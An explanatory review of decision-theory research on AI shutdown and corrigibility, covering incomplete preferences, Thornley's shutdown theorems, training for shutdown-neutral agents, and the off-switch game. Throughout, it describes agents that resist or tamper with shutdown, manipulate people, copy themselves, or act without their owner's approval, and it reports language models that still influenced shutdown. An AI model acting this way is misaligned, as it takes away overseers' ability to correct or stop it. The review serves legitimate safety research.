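Suppose the robot can arrive at the workshop with a full battery (A), arrive there with slightly less charge (A-minus), or go to the library (B). It prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. Thornley calls this kind of missing comparison a preferential gap. It differs from indifference. If the robot were indifferent between A and B, the slight loss of charge would make it prefer B to A-minus. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that such preferences are everywhere in ordinary life.

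The standard money pump for completeness takes two trades:

1. The robot has A, and someone offers B in exchange. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. Someone then offers A-minus in exchange for B. It doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so it may accept again.

If it accepts both, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A. But its preferences only permit these trades, whereas the diner's preferences favored every swap. Thornley suggests a rule under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the robot refuses A-minus and keeps B, which avoids the loss. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B. Thornley shows that the rule works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

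Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a more general version. The agent compares whole plans and, among those it finds acceptable, picks one that was not worse than any other acceptable plan at an earlier point. This protects agents whether they reconsider their plan at every step, reason backward from the end, or stick to their first plan. It also works under uncertainty, although for agents that keep reconsidering, the proof assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference.

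By the robot test, the coherence argument therefore requires completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated choices without having a single utility function. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that dropping completeness from related axioms leaves an agent with a set of expected utilities instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only if every expected utility in the set is higher for the first.

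If an agent's preferences can be incomplete, fewer goals require it to stay on, but they still outnumber those that require it to switch off. Suppose the robot has two independent random rankings of Off, the library and the workshop, and rejects an option only if both rankings put the same alternative above it. It then has to stay on in 7/18 of cases (39%), has to switch off in 1/9 (11%), and may do either in the remaining half. With a single ranking, it has to stay on in two-thirds of cases and switch off in one-third. If the robot with two rankings picks at random among its acceptable options, it still stays on two-thirds of the time. Thornley has proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown.

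### Bargaining toward completeness

John Wentworth once argued that nothing was wrong with an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. He retracts this in *Why Not Subagents?*, where he and David Lorell argue that such an agent can commit itself to more complete preferences and do better even by its original ones.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether the door to the workshop or the door to the library opens. One of the robot's two utility functions gives the workshop 10, the library −1 and the hall 0. The other gives the workshop −1, the library 10 and the hall 0. The robot prefers neither room to the hall, so if it moves only when it has a preference for moving, it stays where it is. Before the coin lands, it can compare four plans:

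| Plan | Expected utility, first function | Expected utility, second function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Enter whichever room opens | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Enter only the workshop | 5 | −0.5 |
| Enter only the library | −0.5 | 5 |

Both of the robot's utility functions rank entering whichever room opens above staying in the hall, so a compromise between them is possible. A robot that keeps to this compromise acts as if its utility function were the sum of the two.

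Petersen's rule also excludes staying in the hall, but it allows any of the other three plans. Each of these maximizes some weighted sum of the two functions, so once the robot picks one, it acts like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen doesn't count this as completing its preferences, because the robot was free to pick any of the three at the start. A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this only moves the whole process of completion to the first step. The reader is right about how the robot behaves once it has a plan, but its original preferences still don't determine which plan it picks. For agents that don't foresee their later options, Petersen proves that some gaps in their preferences always remain.

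The bargain also relies on independence. The robot prefers a coin flip between the two rooms to the hall, although it prefers neither room to the hall. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this: if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman proves that this axiom conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. An agent with such preferences must therefore give up one of the two, even if nobody can exploit it. If it keeps the axiom and gives up independence, it has no preference for the bargain.

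### Whether training removes exploitable behavior

The philosopher Adam Bales challenges every step of the coherence argument, including the claim that capable agents avoid exploitation. The case for that claim is that developers will work hard to make systems competent and will discard those that perform badly. Bales accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it leads to full compliance with the axioms. Compliance protects an agent only from people who know its preferences and can offer the right trades. A fraudster can still cheat a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it. Compliance also takes computation and training effort that might be more useful elsewhere.

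Company boards show that exploitable decision-makers can survive competition. Suppose two of three directors prefer plan X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each director can have a consistent ranking, but majority votes produce a cycle like the diner's. The forum discussion *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* gives an economy as another possible case. People who care about some event spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence if it doesn't happen. The economy's preferences in one situation then depend on the chance of another, which violates independence, yet economies grow more powerful over time.

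Bales also points out that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a cent to avoid any risk of a bad outcome, however tiny, which may be unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss. Bales concludes, more modestly, that training will probably push systems closer to expected-utility maximization, especially in situations they often meet. This claim is more plausible than the original premise, but it doesn't support theorems that need exact maximization.

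### Coherent about what?

Even if the coherence argument succeeded, it alone would not let us predict an agent's behavior, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent looks like the victim of a money pump, but it may value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three, in which case it got what it wanted each time.

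Turner made this point precise by applying orbits to preferences. Relabeling the outcomes in a coherent set of preferences likewise relabels its utility function, so coherent preferences favor power in the same proportions as utility functions do. Coherence therefore predicts behavior only given an assumption about what the preferences are over. It is some evidence that an agent will keep its options open where the power-seeking theorems apply, but no evidence if the preferences are over histories that include the agent's own actions.

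### How coherent language models are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to choose between two outcomes at a time. The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually with ten samples per prompt, and fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ²:

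P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between the means into a probability. The fit improved as models got larger, and the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also gave each lottery a value closer to the average utility of its outcomes.

The evidence on completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy, but an agent that is indifferent between two options has complete preferences without being decisive. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the first result as indifference, but a preferential gap could produce the same answers. To tell them apart, researchers would have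 to add a few dollars to the $3,000 and see whether GPT-4o then chose the money in either order. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) classifies the same kind of order-dependent answer as a violation of completeness.

Forcing a model to choose can also create an apparent ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o's answers valued lives in 11 countries unequally on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When a five-point scale let it answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison.

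Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to testing small improvements. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Pass rates averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations, and ranged from 10.1% for a model with only basic pretraining to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

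This standard is strict, since even a drop from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. Most models' choices still followed the general trend. Flat stretches pass, so the test detects reversals but not preferential gaps. The results count against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, because GPT-5.4 scored lower than its smaller Mini version. Reasoning raised the score of the smallest GPT-5.4 model from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier tests of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms that found widespread violations, though fewer when models reasoned for longer. It also describes other work that built working money pumps against language models.

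Some inconsistent choices may come from a mixture of rankings that are each consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. Asked to choose whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A model that draws one of several rankings for each answer can produce such a cycle, much as the directors' votes do, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single noisy ranking. But some models' answers to factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger, also required several rankings, so several rankings need not mean several sets of values.

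A model can also rank outcomes coherently without being motivated by the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred the text written for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, because text they wrote after simply being urged to try harder won 76.8% of comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But those answers concern hypothetical cases, whereas the agents in the theorems act on their utilities in everything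 they do.

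## Theorems that useful agents resist shutdown

Some researchers study shutdown more directly, by modeling an agent with an off button that it may be able to tamper with. Their theorems describe what a useful agent will do if it cares at all about whether someone presses the button, without counting goals or treating them as random.

### The 2015 requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down. To study part of this problem, they look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

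1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, sees whether someone has pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. It gets utility from the task if nobody presses the button and from shutting down if somebody does. They prove that the agent will sacrifice some of its task to make a press less likely if shutting down has a low enough utility, and will make a sacrifice to cause a press if that utility is high enough.

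Suppose the task is worth 10 units of utility and people press the shutdown button half the time if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent can give up 1 unit of task utility to change the chance of a press to 10% or 90%. Let *c* be the utility of shutting down.

| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* |
| Make a press less likely | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* |
| Make a press more likely | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* |

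The agent leaves the button alone if *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25. If the penalty for tampering is only 0.1, the range narrows to about 9.78 to 10.03, and if the penalty is close to zero, *c* has to be almost exactly 10.

A suitable value exists in this small model, but it changes as the agent learns how well its task is going. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown than it did before. Soares and colleagues examine utility indifference, a correction that keeps the values of shutdown and continued operation equal, and show that it fails some of the requirements. They write that "it seems possible that no simple combination" of task and shutdown utilities will work, but they leave the problem open and prove no general impossibility theorem.

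### Leave, Prevent or Cause

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves more general results, and the first doesn't require the agent to have a utility function. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone (Leave), try to lower the chance that it is pressed (Prevent), or try to raise that chance (Cause). At first, Thornley assumes that these choices affect nothing else.

The First Theorem states that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably choose Cause. It has six conditions:

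| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts its next choice and takes that into account now |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care how it treated the button, only about what follows |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between things it finds equally good makes no difference to it |
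| Transitivity | Its preferences chain together, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y |

The proof for an agent that prefers to keep running goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent doesn't care how it treated the button, so running after Prevent is as good as running after Leave or Cause. The same is true of shutting down.
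2. The three options therefore differ only in the chance of running.
3. By Better Chances, the agent prefers the option with the highest chance of running, which is Prevent.

This theorem doesn't establish whether a useful agent will have a preference about the button. The Second Theorem addresses that question by adding Completeness to Option Set Independence and Transitivity. If an agent that satisfies these conditions lacks a preference between X and Y, and prefers Z to X, it also prefers Z to Y.

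Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can live a short or a long life and find between 0 and 5 facts in either, and it prefers more facts to fewer if the length is the same. This gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. The agent can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six of these pairs, because each short life can be exactly as good as only one long life.

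We can't infer from the number of pairs how often an agent will face each one. But if the agent cares only about the number of facts it finds, the six exceptions are the pairs in which it finds the same number in both lives. Whenever running longer would let it find more facts, the agent has a reason to prevent a press.

The Third Theorem covers cases in which the agent must give something up to tamper. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down at the second step or runs through that step without finding anything. Then it would give up the 50 facts to avoid shutting down at the second step and find the 101. More patient agents would sacrifice more. In other cases, the theorem implies that the agent would make a sacrifice to be shut down earlier. Designers could make agents less patient, but Thornley points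 out that this would also make them less useful. Whether an agent actually resists depends on how much it would have to give up to do so, which the theorem doesn't specify.

Thornley's theorems show that an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. This is weaker than the result that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) attribute to Thornley in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which is that no agent in a standard decision-theoretic framework can be both useful and possible to shut down. Thornley uses the theorems to look for solutions, asking of each condition whether a useful agent could violate it and whether violating it would help. An agent that violated Backward Induction, for example, couldn't think even one step ahead. In the 2024 paper, Thornley finds no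 condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

Another response is to accept that the agent will want to shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) argues that an agent with this goal would switch itself off instead of harming people if it escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might deliberately do harm to make someone press the shutdown button, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious.

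### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) later proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, a sequence of states and actions that ends in shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

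A POST-agent that makes paperclips would choose a short life with ten paperclips over a short life with five, but would have no preference between a short life with five and a long life with a million. Human preferences rarely have gaps this large. Thornley might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, whether or not the mint had chocolate chips, but would take the pistachio if the mint had raisins. For a POST-agent, no change is big enough to create a preference between lives of different lengths. Smaller gaps leave some resistance to shutdown. The robot with two random rankings, for example, had to stay on in 39% of cases.

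In real choices, an agent is usually uncertain how long it will run before shutdown. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies roughly that the agent is neutral, meaning that it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose a robot gets 2 units of utility if someone shuts it down early and 10 if nobody does, and each is equally likely. It can lower the chance of early shutdown to 10% by giving up 1 unit in either case. An ordinary maximizer resists, because its expected utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 if it resists and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 if it doesn't. A neutral robot compares lives of the same length. Resisting gives it 1 instead of 2 in a short life and 9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it doesn't resist.

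This result depends on the agent having to sacrifice something to resist shutdown. If tampering requires no sacrifice, as in the First Theorem, the robot has no reason to avoid it and may choose Prevent at random. It may also block the button as a side effect of something that helps its task, such as moving to a faster computer. POST removes the incentive to make sacrifices for a longer life, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to protect the button.

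Completeness is essential to the Second and Third Theorems by the robot test. Thornley proposes to train agents to have incomplete preferences, so nobody needs to show that they would have them by default. Such an agent can also avoid money pumps without completing its preferences, so the remaining question is whether the training works.

### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to choose the same trajectory length every time, because every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before.

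As a simplified example, suppose the agent plays two rounds and can choose a short or long life in each. It earns 1 per round for doing as well as possible at either length, but only 0.9 in the second round if it repeats the length from the first. It doesn't remember the first round, so it can't deliberately alternate. Always choosing the same length earns 1.9 in total. Choosing each length half the time earns 1.95 on average, because the agent repeats itself only half the time.

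Two measures show whether the training has worked:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = *l*) × log₂ Pr(L = *l*)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = *l*) × (expected coins at length *l* ÷ best possible expected coins at length *l*)

Pr(L = *l*) is the probability that the agent's life has length *l*. When there are two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent always collects as many coins as possible for the length it chooses.

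Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to move around small grids, and the agents learned to be both neutral and useful. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to agents based on deep neural networks and to two language models. The deep-learning agents scored 11% or 18% higher on Usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. The language models scored close to the maximum.

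A harder test put the language models in a setting unlike their training, where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results before and after DReST training:

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest option | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

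The first row matters more for safety than the second, where the training looks almost completely successful. A fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, but Qwen still did so with an average probability of 30%. Given ten independent chances at that rate, it would interfere at least once with a probability of 97%. The training clearly carried over to the new setting, but not well enough to rely on.

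### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad objects that Usefulness leaves out an important part of being useful. In Thorstad's example, a grid contains two coins, and the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the neutral agent can reach just one coin in the short game, it collects 1.5 coins on average. Its Usefulness is still 1, the maximum, because it collects as many coins as possible at each game length.

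The loss grows with the value of the longer game. If the long game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent an average of 50.5. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. That person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

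Thorstad's objection holds for tasks in which the agent should keep itself running. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to recharge its battery just to avoid shutting down. The objection is weaker when a person decides how long the agent should work, because extending how long it runs isn't part of its task.

### Asking the agent to stop

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to shut down once it knows someone has asked it to. Similarly, Thorstad's dog prefers to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but prefers to drop it when told to. Thorstad therefore gives Thornley's model an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

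A shutdown request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose a robot values running at 10 if all goes well and at −1,000 if it causes a disaster, and values shutdown at 0. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1%, running is worth about 9. If a request raises its estimate to 5%, running is worth −40.5, so it prefers to shut down. The First Theorem still holds, but it now implies that the robot will choose Cause. Thorstad doesn't regard this as a failure, since an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

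The agent may also care about respecting the request itself. It would then prefer complying to ignoring the request and blocking the button, even if everything afterward were the same. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. By the robot test, this condition is essential too.

Both replies depend on what the agent values. A robot that doesn't mind a disaster has no reason to stop when it learns that one is likely. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximize people's internal satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

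Thornley argues that training can't yet give us confidence that an agent will reliably avoid tampering with the shutdown button. Designers could penalize an agent for blocking someone's path to the button, but it might learn to avoid only that behavior. It could still mislead people, threaten them, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. No simple rule separates tampering from acceptable behavior. For example, it's acceptable for an agent to avoid shutdown by satisfying its user, but not by manipulating them. Even an agent trained to avoid tampering in general might still do it if it later found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Thornley expects POST to be easier to train because it doesn't depend on such complicated human judgments.

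Thorstad replies that designers would need to train this specific aversion only if their agents were already inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. An agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that cares so little about people.

Thorstad asks whether the theorem shows that catastrophic resistance is likely, which it doesn't without further assumptions about what agents value. Thornley instead wants assurance that an agent will never resist, which an agent that usually obeys can't provide. The ShutdownMod trials support both points, because the models usually complied but sometimes ignored requests they had confirmed were genuine.

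Benavoli and colleagues prove a version of Thornley's result by assuming that preferences about the task and about shutdown are independent, so that the two utilities add up. The conflict disappears if the value of shutting down depends on what the person has asked for, and if obeying is infinitely more important than the task. The second condition gives up the continuity axiom, because no chance of success at the task, however high, could justify even a tiny risk of disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences are hard to learn from data about people's choices.

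### Ranked objectives

Nayebi also puts obedience above the task, but with finite weights. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, an agent has five objectives, in descending order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. It maximizes their weighted sum:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The deference objective, U₁, is 1 if the agent waits for a person's approval and −1 if it acts on its own or switches itself off. Suppose task utility lies between −10 and 10, and the weights are 73 for deference, 43 for not interfering with the off switch, 42 for truthfulness, 41 for avoiding side effects and 1 for the task. Waiting instead of acting gains 146 points for deference. Acting can't gain anything on the switch objective, because waiting doesn't interfere with the switch. It could gain at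 most 84 for truthfulness, 41 for avoiding side effects and 20 for the task, a total of 145, so the agent waits.

The framework addresses all five of the 2015 requirements, though partly through the rules of the model:

| Requirement | How the framework meets it |
|---|---|
| Shut down when asked | The agent waits, and the rules of the game switch it off if the person chooses Off |
| Don't prevent a press | The agent loses utility if it changes whether the switch works |
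| Don't cause a press | It loses utility for switching itself off, making false statements or having side effects |
| Build only obedient agents | In the version with many rounds, new agents inherit the same objectives by definition |
| Otherwise pursue the task | It does the task as well as the other objectives allow |

Nayebi also proves an impossibility result more general than anything in *Corrigibility*. No agent that maximizes a single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, switching off always gives a reward of 0, and one action permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice as high as any reward it could otherwise get. These are substantial assumptions, while in *Corrigibility* the designer chooses the value of shutting down.

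Nayebi says that ranking the objectives avoids this impossibility. But the agent still maximizes a single number, a weighted sum of the five objectives. The positive result holds because that sum directly rewards waiting and the one-round game doesn't include the action that replaces the reward.

The guarantees don't contradict Thornley's theorems either, because an agent that values waiting and a working switch for their own sake violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Nayebi's theorem shows that such an agent is obedient in the model if it has the right objectives with the right weights. It doesn't show how to train one. Nayebi acknowledges that the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models and that researchers still need methods for learning the objectives.

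The weights address Thornley's worry that an aversion to tampering might be too weak, as long as task utility stays within its assumed limits. They do less to address the worry that it might be too narrow. The model counts a message as truthful if every sentence in it is true, even if the selection of facts is misleading. Nayebi relies on the side-effect penalty to rule out misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent penalized for deception would still have a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the definition of deception missed.

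Obedience also doesn't guarantee good results, because the person in charge may make bad decisions. To prove that people benefit on average in the one-round game, Nayebi borrows two conditions from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). The person must switch the agent off whenever letting it act would be worse in expectation, and immediate shutdown must not be harmful on average.

The one-round guarantee tolerates some errors in training. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an unwanted side effect is at most

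(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Here ε_ctrl measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best possible, ε_model measures errors in the objectives the agent has learned, and the three Δs are the margins by which the safety objectives outweigh lower ones. If each margin is 10 and the combined error is 0.1, the probability of failure is at most 3%.

A reader of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's post summarizing the work, objected that an agent with strictly ranked objectives would spend all its effort on the first, because any tiny improvement there would outweigh everything below it. Nayebi replied that the safety objectives apply to one step at a time. Once the agent has waited for approval, it can't improve its deference any further, so it can attend to its other objectives. The reader accepted that this works in the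 model, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that was shortsighted about safety in the right way.

The theorem for many rounds requires an agent that is shortsighted about everything. It assumes that each margin is greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, where B is the largest possible task utility. One of the margins can't be larger than α₄, while the theorem's other conditions on the weights make the sum more than 4.5 times α₄. Together, these conditions require 9γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1, so γ must be below 0.1. The bound on the probability of failure also includes a factor that grows more than tenfold with each round and exceeds 11,000 by the fifth, so the bound is useful only if the errors are extremely small.

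Thornley's Third Theorem gives little reason to worry about an agent this impatient. With a discount factor γ below 0.1, the agent would give up 50 facts now only if it could find more than 500 at the next step.

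## The off-switch game and the assumptions behind deference

Nayebi's agent waits for a person's approval because its objectives reward waiting. A robot that only wants to give people what they want can also have a reason to wait, if it isn't sure what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to prove the best-known positive result on shutdown. Thorstad lists the game among the formal results that researchers use to argue against the claim that dangerous AI systems would be hard to shut down.

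### Acting, switching off and waiting

The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action has utility *U* for the person, and switching off has utility 0. The person knows *U* but can't fully explain it to the robot, which has only probabilities for the possible values of *U*. The robot tries to maximize the person's utility.

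1. A person who never makes mistakes lets the robot act if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative.
2. Waiting therefore yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger.
3. Acting yields *U* and switching off yields 0, so waiting is never worse than either.
4. If the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, waiting is better on average than both.

Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2.

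| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If it is harmful | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +4 | −6 | 2.0 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | +4 | 0 | 3.2 |

The robot waits, even though it is fairly confident the action is good. Let *G* be the expected gain from the good case, 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and *L* the expected loss from the harmful one, 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Acting is worth *G* − *L* and waiting is worth *G*, so waiting beats the next best choice by the smaller of *G* and *L*, which is 1.2 here.

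Waiting helps only because the person's decision depends on *U*. A faulty switch that stopped the robot at random one time in five would lower the value of acting from 2.0 to 1.6. A person who makes no mistakes also stops the robot one time in five, but only when *U* is negative. In Thornley's button model, blocking the button changes only the chance that the robot keeps running, but in the off-switch game, bypassing the person also lowers the average value of running from 4 to 2.

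The result depends on the robot being uncertain about *U*. If the robot knows *U* exactly, waiting can at best tie with the better of the other two choices, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it ties only if the person is perfectly rational. Designers can strengthen the incentive to wait by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but the robot then produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

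### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or harmful. Waiting is then worth (1 − ε)*G* − ε*L*, or 3.2 − 4.4ε in the example. This falls to 2.0, the value of acting, when ε is about 0.27. Above that error rate, the robot acts without asking. In general, waiting stops being the best choice at

ε* = min(*G*, *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

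The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes to end deference:

| Chance that the action is harmful | Best choice without the person | Value of that choice | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Error rate that ends deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Switch off | 0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 20% | Act | 2.0 | 3.2 | 27% |
| 5% | Act | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 1% | Act | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |

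Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already saw that human error could end deference. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also analyze a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and who approves the action with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

A higher β means more mistakes. In the example, deference ends when β is about 4.6, at which point the person stops the good action 30% of the time and allows the harmful one 21% of the time. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

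Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(*U*) measures how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random.

Real beliefs and mistakes need not follow these curves. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average utility of a good action and of a bad one, and the person's reliability in each case. If the person stops a good action with probability ε₁ and allows a bad one with probability ε₂, waiting in the example is worth 3.2(1 − ε₁) − 1.2ε₂. If the person approves everything, waiting is worth the same as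 acting, so this robot has no reason to avoid asking. It does have a reason if the person never allows a bad action but stops more than 37.5% of good ones, because waiting is then worth less than acting.

Wängberg and colleagues represent an error-prone person as someone who sometimes tries to minimize their own utility, which Benavoli and colleagues call unrealistic. But with only two options, the wrong choice is the same as the utility-minimizing one, so this assumption doesn't affect the expected values. Benavoli and colleagues instead model a person with limited ability to judge the options, and prove that the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the person's utility. They also show that someone forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. This looks like error to the robot, which would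 weaken its reason to defer.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can stop an AI from deferring to a person. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, and thinks the booking's utility is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected utility of 40, and asking a perfectly reliable owner first has an expected utility of 40.5. If the owner's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, the assistant books without asking. Neth points out that people lie about their preferences, even to themselves, and that the assistant may also mishear them. At any error rate above zero, an assistant that is confident enough that the booking is good won't ask.

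This variant reverses the conclusion with a very plausible change and shows that deferring is different from learning. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would be willing to hear the owner's answer if it could still decide for itself, but it would book the hotel whatever the owner said. When it defers, it has to accept a refusal it considers probably mistaken.

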